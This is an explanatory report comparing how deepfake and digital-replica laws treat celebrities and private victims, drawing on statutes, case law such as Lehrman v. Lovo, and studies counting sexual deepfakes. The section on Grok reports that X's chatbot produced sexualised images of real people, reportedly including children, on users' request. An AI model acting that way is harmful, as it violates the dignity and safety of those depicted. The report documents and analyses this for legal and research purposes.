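# Do synthetic media laws protect famous people more than ordinary victims?

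## Three kinds of law and the steps of a claim

Synthetic media are images, video or audio generated or altered by computer. Nearly all the legal argument about them concerns media that reproduce a real person's likeness or voice, commonly called "deepfakes". *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) traces the word to a Reddit user who went by that name in 2017 and applied it to pornographic images with swapped faces.

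Legislators in the United States have recently preferred the term "digital replica". The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), uses it for any image, video or audio recording that realistically but falsely depicts an individual, whether or not its maker used AI. A replica may have the person's full consent, as when the rapper Eminem danced beside a younger replica of himself in a 2024 music video. Most of the disputes are about replicas made without consent.

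Legal definitions differ on whether a replica has to fool anyone. Pennsylvania's criminal statute covers only a forged likeness that would probably deceive a reasonable person, while California's civil law on sexual fakes has no such condition. The difference matters to victims because a fake nude of a classmate is humiliating even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Three kinds of law

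The oldest of the three kinds of law gives people control over the commercial use of their identity. In October 2023 the actor Tom Hanks warned that an advertisement for a dental plan used an AI version of him. American law deals with such cases chiefly through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness (the features by which others recognise them) under state law. Other countries have personality rights, which protect dignity as well as money and usually belong to everyone. British performers are still asking for such rights. In November 2026 several famous actors signed an open letter on the subject from their union, Equity, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government to take action* (2026).

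Digital replica laws are newer. In April 2023 an anonymous producer's song, "Heart on My Sleeve", used cloned voices of the recording artists Drake and The Weeknd and drew over fifteen million views on social media. Neither artist knew of it before its release. A digital replica law targets the clone itself, so it can cover uses that sell nothing. By August 2026 eight American states had one, according to the law blog Byte Back, and a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, was before Congress. The boundary between these laws and the older right of publicity is unclear. Rothman told the Copyright Office that Hanks and the two musicians had straightforward claims under existing publicity law, jurisdictional hurdles aside.

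Intimate image laws, the third kind, forbid making or sharing sexual images of a person without consent. The typical victim is a student whose classmate has run an ordinary photograph of her through a nudification tool, an app or website that turns it into a nude. This happened to teenagers in New Jersey, and one of them campaigned successfully for a state law against it. American states began passing intimate image laws about 2013 to deal with real photographs, and many later extended them to synthetic images. In 2025 Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images in certain circumstances.

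Copyright seldom gives victims of synthetic media much help, because it protects works, and a person's face or voice is not a work. Ginsburg and Austin (2025), in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*, imagine the singer Taylor Swift finding a video in which a convincing copy of her performs a song she never sang. If the software learned the patterns of her voice and generated new sounds, it copied no recording. If it reused a recording or a photograph, the copyright may well belong to a record company or a photographer. An ordinary person who posted the source video herself may have signed away the relevant rights in the platform's terms of service.

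### The five steps

A person depicted in a fake has to get through five steps before any of these laws does much good. They must hold a right, find someone who is liable for breaching it, get the material removed, obtain a remedy (money, a court order or somebody's punishment), and pay for the process or find someone who will. The order can change, and most victims want removal first, but failure at one step can make success at the others worthless.

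American law is fairly generous at the first step. Rothman finds that almost every state lets a living person sue over unauthorised use of their name, likeness or voice. Only a minority limit any such claim to people with commercially valuable identities, and they do so mainly for rights that continue after death.

Finding someone to hold liable is harder, and how hard depends on the kind of fake. In November 2026 the basketball player LeBron James sued over an AI advertisement that allegedly used his likeness and a simulation of his voice. The defendant is a sports app company, according to EconoTimes' *LeBron James Sues PlayVision Over AI Ad Allegedly Using His Likeness* (2026), so he had a business to sue. But the maker of a fake nude may be someone behind an untraceable account, or a fifteen-year-old with no money. Ginsburg and Austin think many makers of sexual fakes are abroad. Often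 the only defendant a victim can reach is the platform that carries the material, and in the United States Section 230 can block that suit.

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law bars a claim when the defendant provides or uses an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material, and someone else supplied the material. The law does not protect platforms from federal criminal prosecution, though most courts that have considered the question refuse to let victims bring civil suits based on the same crime. It also does not apply to laws "pertaining to intellectual property", a phrase Congress did not define.

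If the right of publicity counts as intellectual property under this exception, its holder can sue the platform. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit let a newscaster's publicity claim against Facebook go ahead, but the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, had ruled in 2007 that the exception does not cover such claims. Someone suing over distress or invasion of privacy cannot use the exception, so it helps only people who can describe their injury as a taking of property. An ordinary person may try to do so, but a fake nude that circulates for free fits badly into a law about commercial use.

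Under a notice and removal procedure, the victim sends the platform a valid request, and the platform must take the material down without waiting for a court. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to do this for intimate images. It is less clear that the Act can be enforced against a platform that refuses. Rothman points to a 2026 decision in which a federal district court in Texas suggested that Section 230 blocks platform liability.

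What a victim can obtain beyond removal depends first on whether the law includes a private right of action, the power of the injured person to sue. Without one, the victim must rely on a prosecutor or regulator to take up the case. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a victim whose request goes unanswered cannot sue the platform under the Act. American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* noted this gap while the bill was pending. In 2022, Congress created a private right of action against people who disclose intimate images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes it as unsettled whether that right extends to synthetic images, since the 2022 law does not mention them. Some states let victims of synthetic images sue; New York, for example, allows suits over both real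 and synthetic images. A right to sue is not always better than public enforcement, which costs the victim nothing, while a lawsuit is expensive. But the victim can at least decide to start a lawsuit.

A claimant who can sue must ordinarily prove her losses to receive damages. A famous actor can use past endorsement fees as evidence of what an advertiser should have paid. A private individual, someone with no public recognition and no market for their likeness, has no such evidence. The usual solution is statutory damages, a sum or range set by law that a successful claimant can receive without proving a financial loss. California already recognised a right against appropriation of identity, and in 1971 its legislature added statutory damages and recovery of lawyers' fees so that people who were not celebrities could afford to use that right. The Copyright Office recommended similar provisions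 for any federal law on digital replicas. Rothman's survey shows that some states still don't have them.

Some invented figures show why both parts are needed. In money terms a claim is worth bringing only if the chance of winning multiplied by the award exceeds the claimant's own legal costs. Let the chance be 60% and the costs $40,000. An actor who normally charges $500,000 expects $300,000 and sues. A private individual whose photograph was worth $300 to the advertiser expects $180 and stays at home. Statutory damages of $5,000 raise her expectation to $3,000, which is no use. If the loser must also pay her lawyers when she wins, she expects 60% of $45,000, or $27,000, and that is still too little. She breaks even only when her chance of winning is close to 90%. Fixed damages and fee recovery together can rescue a strong small claim, but they leave a doubtful one where it was. (A lawyer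 who works for a share of the award would change who bears the risk, though $5,000 is not much to share.)

So a law can treat people equally at the first step of a claim but unequally at the last. The actor and the private individual have the same right against the same advertiser, but only the actor has any reason to use it.

### Three meanings of "protects more"

The claim that these laws protect famous people more can mean three things, and people who disagree about it are often talking about different ones.

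The claim that synthetic media laws protect famous people more may mean that only famous people hold the right. Such a law contains a fame threshold, which requires a claimant to be publicly recognised or have a commercially valuable likeness. New York's right over replicas of the dead, for example, covers only performers. Some courts have likewise required a claimant's name or likeness to have "intrinsic value". The evidence is in statutes and judgments, and is comparatively easy to collect. Both the wording of a law and how courts apply it matter, since a condition such as commercial use can exclude most private individuals without mentioning fame.

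The claim that these laws protect famous people more may also mean that everyone holds the right but few can use it. The text of a statute settles very little on this point. Testing it requires evidence on who sues, what they recover, what their lawyers charge and how long platforms take to respond. That evidence is patchy because many cases settle on unpublished terms, and victims who give up leave no court record. If few private individuals appear in court files, they may lack the money to sue, but they may also have gone to the police, or had the image removed and wanted to take the matter no further.

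The dispute over the NO FAKES bill comes partly from confusing these two meanings. Byte Back reads the bill as protecting all individuals, which correctly describes who would hold the right. Ginsburg and Austin examined the drafting of the 2025 version and found little concern for less well-known victims, which is compatible with Byte Back's reading.

The third meaning is that famous people receive more protection because they face more fakes. This would be an inequality in totals, and perhaps not an unfair one. Testing it requires comparing rates. If platforms remove 300 of 1,000 fakes of celebrities and 30 of 100 fakes of private individuals, celebrities have ten times as many removals, but the rate is 30% for both groups. However, fakes of private individuals tend to spread through group chats and schools, where researchers don't count them. If there were another 200 of those, all still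 in circulation, the true rate for private individuals would be 10%. Such undercounting makes the law appear to protect ordinary victims better than it does. The comparison also depends on whether one counts views or victims. A single sexual fake of Taylor Swift reached 47 million views on X before the platform suspended the account that posted it, which is an enormous amount of abuse measured by views but involves only one victim.

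### Between the famous and the private

Dividing people into celebrities and everyone else leaves out the many who have some of the advantages of fame but not others.

Working voice actors are the clearest case, because their voices have a market price but hardly anyone knows their names. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two of them alleged that Lovo paid them for recordings it said were only for research, then cloned their voices and offered the clones to customers of its text-to-speech software. In 2025 a federal court in New York let their claims under the state's privacy and publicity statute proceed. Unlike a student, they could show what their work was worth, but they lacked the publicity a film star can use to shame a company into settling.

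Small content creators earn part of their living from their likeness, and their cases can involve all three kinds of law at once. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* describes a lifestyle creator who agreed to be a brand ambassador for an underwear company and then sued it, claiming that it had made an AI version of her and posted a video in which she appeared partially nude. Her allegations involve the taking of a commercial likeness, a digital replica and a sexualised image. Her earlier agreement with the company may complicate the question of consent, a problem that people targeted by strangers do not have.

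Local politicians are publicly known, but there is no market for their names or voices. A cloned voice of a candidate for mayor of Chicago appeared to condone police brutality. Nobody was using it to sell anything, so a right limited to commercial use would have given the candidate little help. Defamation law is the obvious alternative, but it is harder on people in public life than on private individuals. The First Amendment's protection of free speech requires public officials and public figures to prove that whoever made a damaging false statement knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A town councillor can therefore face this heavier burden of proof with no endorsement income to claim and no more money for lawyers than an ordinary resident.

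## Who appears in harmful synthetic media

Comparing rates of protection requires knowing who appears in the fakes. Most of the evidence concerns sexual images. Researchers have counted these images on X, on forums and in libraries of AI models, and pollsters have asked teenagers about them. Depending on the source, celebrities are either the great majority of the people depicted or about a quarter of them.

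### Grok on X

Users of the social network X can ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs by replying to someone's post, and the altered picture appears publicly in the same thread. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology measured how often this produces sexualised images of real people.

X had refused researchers access to its data, so they used ten accounts to view Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, collecting about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received an intimate image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations with available images. In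 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person pictured. Excluding those cases lowers the rate to 2.94%.

The most common request, made in 60% of the confirmed cases, was for more revealing clothing. In about 42% of cases, users asked Grok to remove clothes or expose more of the body. The requests came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases.

Fontana and colleagues then used the same AI model to describe each person targeted, based on the conversation's text and images. Content creators made up 25.1% of the entries, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult content creators 6.2% and politicians 5.3%. Another 16.7% fitted none of these groups. The model classified 80.9% of the targets as feminine-presenting.

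The figure for gender is much more reliable than the figures for fame. When two people checked 200 of the entries, the model matched their agreed answer on gender 99.5% of the time but on public role only 52%. The checkers often disagreed about role too. A photograph and a brief profile rarely show whether a woman is a private individual or earns money from her posts, and neither the model nor the checkers could look her up. Most of the model's errors were among private individuals, content creators and "other", which together make up about 65% of the entries. Fontana and colleagues treat 22.7% as a conservative estimate for private individuals, since some may be hidden in the other categories. But the model could also have mistaken small creators for private individuals, so the true share might be lower. The combined figure for celebrities and politicians, about 30% of the targets, is probably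 safer. Many of the rest would have trouble meeting a fame threshold.

Earlier counts of Grok's sexualised images are far higher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December 2025. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and estimated a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all, though with so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a separate analysis for the New York Times, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine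 days.

The 65% and 3% figures use different definitions, so they don't show that the rate fell. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The Delft researchers counted only conversations in which someone explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok supplied it. Their sample also began after several governments had opened investigations. By then, X had limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users and said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The 3% therefore covers only what Grok still produced after these steps, and no earlier figure uses the same definition. The Times journalists found influencers, musicians and actresses among the women depicted, along with women who appeared to be everyday users, but gave no proportions.

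### Where the celebrities are

The videos on MrDeepFakes, a sexual deepfake site that closed in May 2025, mostly showed celebrities. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) found 42,986 videos there in November 2023, showing 3,803 identifiable people. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, whom it defined as people with over 200,000 followers on TikTok or 100,000 on another large platform, so counting the people shown there is a poor way to measure how often ordinary people are targeted.

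Even there, users did not always obey the rule. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 of them, or 14%, fell far below the required following. Twenty-nine had no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom few people outside Guatemala would recognise. The 14% figure is probably too low for everyone depicted, because the researchers did not look up the less frequently depicted half, who are more likely to be obscure.

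A similar selection affects the figures for AI models. With a few dozen photographs of someone, a user can train a small add-on model that makes an image generator reproduce that person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a site for sharing such models, and found 34,439 that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. A search for that tag will find mostly celebrities, though one person it found had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models, which the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Few of the models advertised a sexual purpose in their names, perhaps because the hosting sites forbid it. Nobody knows how many images people have made with them.

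Most targets are not celebrities, however, on a forum where users can request anyone. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people post a photograph and ask others to turn it into sexual material. They identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos, of which 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities. Among the 16,876 requests, the share was about 75%. Some users who fulfilled requests refused to do celebrities, and some wanted to know the target's name and her relationship to the person asking. The sorting was automated, and the software's celebrity labels were right for 88 of 100 test images, so the 55.8% is approximate, though the share among requests is further from an even split.

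Cui and colleagues also set a low threshold for celebrity, at 10,000 followers. A lifestyle blogger with 30,000 followers counts as a celebrity in their figures but would have been too obscure for MrDeepFakes. A stricter definition would have increased the share of non-celebrities on 4chan.

Models and finished images can give opposite impressions of who is targeted, even on the same site. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that the model add-ons people shared on another 4chan board targeted 141 celebrities, all women. Training and sharing a model is worthwhile only if strangers want pictures of the person. Someone who wants a fake of a colleague needs only one photograph and a nudification tool, and leaves no model for researchers to find. These communities also seem hard to disrupt. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory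 and Platform Shocks*, found that activity on three forums did not subside after the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The sources disagree much less about gender. Women were 95.3% of the people Han and colleagues looked up. Women were also the subject of 289 of 321 requests for deepfakes in the paid marketplace that *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines. On Grok, women's share is about 81%, both in the Delft study and among the scantily dressed people in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Mockery of male politicians may partly explain the lower share on Grok, as Donald Trump was among the most frequent named targets in the Delft sample. Female politicians are more exposed to sexual fakes than male ones. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a 2024 investigation that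 found 26 members of Congress on deepfake pornography sites. Of these, 25 were women, though most members of Congress are men.

### What teenagers report

Surveys can reach some of the fakes that circulate in group chats, and one survey shows how the same people can give two different answers about fame. For Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), pollsters questioned 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of those who had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, 64% had seen it of celebrities and 24% had seen it of themselves or people they knew. But of those who had made such content, or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. Fakes of celebrities travel further, so more teenagers see them. The fakes that teenagers make are often of each other. (The 63% includes pictures that people made of themselves, so not all of it is abuse.)

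Estimates of how many teenagers are victims are less reliable. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey by an American child-protection group, 6% of teenagers said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 10% said they knew a victim. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if one teenager in 17 is a victim, a teenager with a couple of dozen friends should usually know one. Perhaps most victims tell nobody, or they are concentrated in a few schools, or some respondents had something milder in mind. The 6% also leaves out victims who have never found out. In the same survey, 2% of young people admitted making such images, and Education Week (2025) reports that 27% of this small group had kept the images to themselves.

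Official reports capture very little of this. Medeiros and colleagues cite a count of nearly 90 schools in 28 countries that have reported such incidents since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. UNICEF (2026), drawing on a study with the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol, estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The methods are too different for the ratio to mean much, but even if the UNICEF figure were ten times too high, there would be about 200 affected children for every identified victim. Cases among adults at work may be just as hard to count. If a man makes a fake of a colleague and shows it to two friends, none of these counts would include it unless someone reported him.

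### Images and people

Counting images rather than people gives more weight to celebrities, because each celebrity appears in so many fakes. MrDeepFakes held an average of about 11 videos per person. The ten most popular targets appeared in 400 to 900 videos each, while over 40% of the people on the site appeared in only one. French investigators found roughly 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on another site, CFake.com, according to Malwarebytes' *deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). That is an average of about 22 items per person.

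Suppose a site holds 1,000 fake images, with ten actresses appearing in 60 each and 400 private individuals in one each. The actresses are in 60% of the images but are only 2.4% of the people shown. Researchers could therefore correctly report that most of the fakes show celebrities if they sample images, or that hardly any victims are famous if they count people.

The 4chan figures can be roughly adjusted to count people instead of items. Cui and colleagues identified 2,700 different celebrities in what works out to about 10,700 items. They don't say how many people appeared in the other 13,400 or so, but they do say that each appeared in only a few. If the average was two, there were about 6,700 of these non-celebrities, and they made up 71% of the people, compared with 56% of the items.

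The same adjustment is riskier for Grok. Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney each appeared in 28 conversations, which inflates the celebrity share. But the Delft sample also contains some very persistent users, and a man who repeatedly asked Grok for pictures of his former girlfriend would inflate the share of private individuals.

The number of people is usually the better measure for judging legal protection, since each victim has to get through the five steps of a claim. But it doesn't measure harm, because a fake that 50 classmates see may hurt a girl more than one that a million strangers see hurts a film star.

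### Advertisements, frauds and false recordings

Non-sexual fakes are harder to count, and how much fame matters depends on what the fake is for. It matters a great deal in false endorsements, so famous people are more exposed to them. Replacing Tom Hanks's face with an unknown man's would not have helped the dental-plan advertisement much, except perhaps if the man were presented as a satisfied customer. But the customers who believe the advertisement are mostly ordinary people, and they also benefit if the celebrity gets it taken down.

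Voice-clone scammers usually imitate someone the victim knows, who is seldom famous. For example, a scammer might clone a man's voice, call his grandmother, say he is in jail, and ask her to send bail money. A right over likeness would belong to the grandson, though he may have no financial loss to claim. The grandmother, who lost her savings, would have a claim for fraud, but against somebody she probably cannot find. A law on digital replicas could therefore give the grandson a right without helping his grandmother.

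A fake recording can also harm a colleague who is not famous. In 2024, police in Maryland arrested a high school athletic director over a fake recording in which the school's principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal was not a celebrity, but the recording put his job and safety at risk because parents and staff knew who he was.

Some evidence suggests that non-sexual fakes are common in schools. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), an American digital rights group, asked students and teachers about fake photographs, video or audio of anyone connected with their school. Forty percent of students and 29% of teachers had heard of a case in the 2023–24 school year. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of 15% of American high school students for sexual deepfakes alone. If the two figures are comparable, well over half of the students who had heard of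 a fake had heard only of non-sexual ones. Neither figure measures how many people were victims, since every student in a school can hear about a single fake of one teacher.

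## Likeness rights that depend on fame or commercial value

Most people who appear in synthetic media have no market for their likeness. They may still be able to use the oldest kind of law, the right to control commercial use of one's identity, but that depends largely on what lawmakers thought the right was for. American law adopted two views of its purpose, fifty years apart, and both still have force.

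### From hurt feelings to lost fees

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled that Abigail Roberson had no right of privacy to enforce against a milling company that had put her portrait on posters for its flour without asking her. Roberson was a young woman who was not famous, and she complained of humiliation rather than unpaid fees. The decision was unpopular, and in 1903 the state legislature made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and allowed the person to sue. These rules survive as sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Preminger and Kugler (2024) explain in *The Right of Publicity Can Save Actors from Deepfake Armageddon* that they protect celebrities and non-celebrities alike.

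The second answer came from a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had contracts for exclusive use of baseball players' photographs, and its rival Topps used photographs of some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only a right of privacy, which they could not transfer, so Haelan had bought nothing it could enforce against a competitor. In *Haelan v. Topps* (1953), a federal appeals court held that people also have a right in the publicity value of their photographs, which they can grant to a company. The judges thought actors and ball-players "would feel sorely deprived if they no longer received money for authorizing advertisements" (quoted in Mayer, 2024, *When Imitation is Not the Sincerest Form of Flattery*).

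*Haelan* did not restrict the new right to famous people. But if the right exists to protect income from advertisements, a court may well ask whether the claimant had any to lose. Preminger and Kugler find that courts and scholars now justify the right of publicity by its economic value more often than by privacy. Some courts require an economic injury before the claim can succeed, then allow damages for humiliation as well. Under that approach, a singer whose voice an advertiser has imitated can recover for humiliation because she has also lost a fee, while a private individual who is just as humiliated but has lost no fee recovers nothing.

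Lil Miquela is a computer-generated character with millions of Instagram followers and a history of brand deals. *AI Influencers and a Right of Publicity* (Schwartz, 2025) concludes that some theories of the right of publicity support protecting characters like her more strongly than real people who are not celebrities. The economic theory leads to this odd result because it treats the law as a reward for investing in a marketable identity, which the company behind Lil Miquela has done and most people haven't. This result is a reason to doubt that rewarding investment can be the law's only purpose.

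### What American states require

Most American states do not require a living claimant to prove fame. In 2000, for instance, a California court let models who were not celebrities claim for commercial use of their photographs. But statutes in Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania protect a person's identity only if it has commercial value, which Pennsylvania defines as value developed by investing time, effort and money. A lifestyle blogger could probably meet that test, but a student whose holiday photograph turns up in an advertisement probably couldn't, and she would have to rely on the older privacy claim that judges developed.

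| Law | Who can claim, or whose heirs can | Main limit on use |
|---|---|---|
| New York, living people | Anyone | Advertising or trade |
| California statute, living people | Anyone | Products, merchandise or advertising |
| Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania statutes | People whose identity has commercial value | Commercial uses |
| New York, after death | Performers, and others whose identity had commercial value when they died | Broad exceptions for news, art and satire |
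| California and Texas, after death | People whose identity had commercial value at or after death | Mainly commercial uses |
| Utah, after death | People who exploited their publicity rights while alive | Mainly commercial uses |

A value requirement is less of an obstacle if a court will infer value from what the defendant did. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), ordinary users complained that Facebook had turned their "likes" into advertisements shown to their friends. Facebook's executives had described recommendations from friends as especially valuable to advertisers. The federal judge in California accepted that the users might have a commercial value among their friends that they lacked among strangers. This reasoning would fit an AI advertisement that shows someone's neighbour praising a product, but it would not help a person whose likeness the maker never tried to sell.

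Commercial value matters most after death. Mayer counted 21 states with statutes protecting publicity rights after death, for between ten and a hundred years. The usual explanation is that publicity rights are property, which passes to the heirs, while a claim for injured feelings ends when the person dies. So the family of a dead actor may be able to stop an advertiser from using a replica of him, but the parents of a murdered child have no equivalent right if someone animates her photograph for a true-crime video. The parents may feel the injury more than the actor's heirs, whose interest may be only financial.

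Nearly all these laws also require commercial use, so they don't cover most fakes of private individuals. People who make such fakes are more likely to want to embarrass the person, or to have sexual pictures of her, than to sell something. California's judge-made right is wider than its statute because it covers a use to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise". A private individual could try to rely on those words to sue someone who made a fake for his own amusement, but she would still have to prove an injury.

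Friends and colleagues can recognise almost anyone's face, but an unnamed voice may mean nothing to a listener who does not know it. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler after Midler refused to appear in a car commercial. California's statute did not help her, because the voice in the commercial belonged to the other singer. Midler won under judge-made law, but the court set a demanding fame threshold by limiting its ruling to a professional singer whose distinctive voice was widely known. Mayer notes that even professional voice actors may have no claim if AI replaces them as an animated character, especially one that several people have voiced.

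### What failed and what survived in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a suit by two voice actors over clones of their voices, shows how several laws treat people whose voices have commercial value but who aren't famous. According to the complaint, Lovo paid Paul Lehrman $1,200 and Linnea Sage $400 for the recordings and sold the clones as Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. The actors found out from a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence, so the judge had to assume that the allegations were true (Oetken, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*).

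The actors' federal trademark claim failed because a trademark identifies where a product comes from, and here the voices were the product. Oetken compared them with photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar. Despite Ruth's fame, his daughters had lost their trademark case because the pictures were the calendar's contents and did not indicate who had made it. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument that the actors' claim must fail because they were not celebrities, since the law requires only that consumers are likely to be confused. A completely anonymous face could not suggest an endorsement, but the actors had alleged that their voices were well known in their trade.

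Fame still had some influence on the result. Courts have long let celebrities use trademark law against false endorsements, on the theory that a celebrity's identity can be both a product and a brand. Oetken was reluctant to extend this exception to actors whom clients hire for their tone and delivery. The actors could have tried to show that the public treated their voices as brands, but the usual evidence includes advertising budgets, consumer studies and press coverage, and famous people have far more of these.

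The other dismissed claims failed for reasons that had little to do with recognition. The clones infringed no copyright because their sounds were new. The actors had not explained how training the software copied their recordings, and Oetken let them try again on that point. Their fraud claim largely repeated their contract claim, and New York fraud law does not allow damages for lost future business. Sage's copyright claim over Lovo's use of her actual recording survived, as did both actors' contract claims and a consumer protection claim based on Lovo's assurance to customers that they were getting full commercial rights.

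The 1903 privacy statute, which now also covers voices, was the actors' best protection against the cloning itself. They had to show that Lovo used their voices in New York, for advertising or trade, without written consent. They did not have to show that they were known outside their profession. Lovo argued that because New York had a newer law on replicas of the dead, the older statute must leave out replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, so the legislature had no need to add living people to the new law. Lovo's use of invented names was not a defence either, since the voices were still recognisable.

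A private individual could use the same statute against a company that cloned her voice for a product, but she would find it harder to prove the voice was hers and to sue in time. Industry professionals signed statements that they recognised the actors' voices, while she would probably have to rely on friends and relatives. She would also have only a year from first publication to sue, even if she found out later. Lehrman and Sage had a plausible argument against this deadline because Lovo's software kept producing new recordings. A private individual has no agent to watch for such uses, and if she discovers after eighteen months that her face was in a single advertisement, she may be too late.

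The actors have not yet won a judgment on their surviving claims. They filed a new complaint in July 2025. Lovo moved to dismiss that too, but then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for liquidating a company, and Oetken paused the case in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) put the company's estimated assets at $245,224. Lehrman and Sage want to represent everyone whose voice Lovo misused, and Lovo had advertised that it built its software from thousands of voices. If even a thousand people split those assets equally, each would get about $245 before lawyers and other creditors were paid, so the absence of a fame threshold does not help them much.

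Newer lawsuits will test how recognisable a person must be. In one, musicians allege that the AI music app Suno lets users type in an artist's name and receive songs that evoke that artist. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that a federal judge let the case continue in November 2026. Such a prompt works only for names that users know. *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that book narrators are among those suing Google and Meta for allegedly using their voices to develop AI systems, and that both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits. A law that protects recognisable voices probably wouldn't protect the narrators if a system blends a thousand voices until nobody can pick out any one of them.

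### Britain's false endorsement rule

English law gives no one, famous or not, a general right over their image. A celebrity whose face appears on a product usually sues for passing off, a rule against misleading customers about who is behind goods or services. In *Irvine v. Talksport* (2002), a radio station had edited a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone so that he seemed to be holding a radio. Irvine won, but he had to show that he had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time and that a considerable part of the audience would think he had endorsed the station. The picture was a simple synthetic image, and the same reasoning would apply to an AI advertisement today.

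A passing off claim requires fame, but fame alone is often not enough. In *Fenty v. Topshop*, the singer Rihanna (whose surname is Fenty) sued over a T-shirt printed with her photograph. Topshop had permission from the photographer, who owned the copyright. She won in 2013, and again on appeal in 2015, because Topshop had publicised its earlier connections with her and the photograph resembled the publicity for one of her albums, so fans could reasonably have thought that she had approved the shirt. If a seller labels an AI picture of a star as unauthorised, the picture may mislead nobody, and then the star has no passing off claim.

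Suppose an advertiser generates a picture of a woman who isn't famous from her social media photographs and uses it to sell slimming pills. She has no goodwill, so she can't sue for passing off even if the advertisement names her. She might have a claim in defamation or under data protection law. But English law gives her nothing as direct as New York's statute, which was written with someone in much the same position in mind.

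### Japan's test of customer appeal

Japan's Supreme Court first ruled on publicity rights in a case brought by Pink Lady, a singing duo who had been stars in the 1970s. A magazine had used photographs of the two performing their routines to illustrate a feature about dieting through dance. They sought ¥3.7 million and lost, according to Japan Zone's *Pink Lady Lose Supreme Court Appeal*. The judges nevertheless recognised that celebrities have publicity rights in their names and images, as The Daily Yomiuri's *Court rules on using stars' images* (2012) reported.

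The Supreme Court of Japan, in *2009 (Ju) 2056* (2012), defined the right as the exclusive use of a name or portrait's "customer appeal", meaning its power to attract buyers. Using a portrait is unlawful if the sole purpose is to exploit that appeal. The court gave three examples: selling the portrait itself as a product, putting it on goods to distinguish them from others, and using it as an advertisement. The dieting article fitted none of these, because the photographs helped to explain its subject. An unknown person does not have this right, because her portrait attracts no customers.

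The fame required may be fairly modest, however. In July 2025, an influencer and former celebrity hostess won a publicity case in Japan's Intellectual Property High Court, which upheld an order barring several companies from using her name and image in their businesses (Sekiguchi, 2025, *Persona-based IP rights upheld in Japan*). She was much less famous than a film star, but her name evidently had some power to attract customers.

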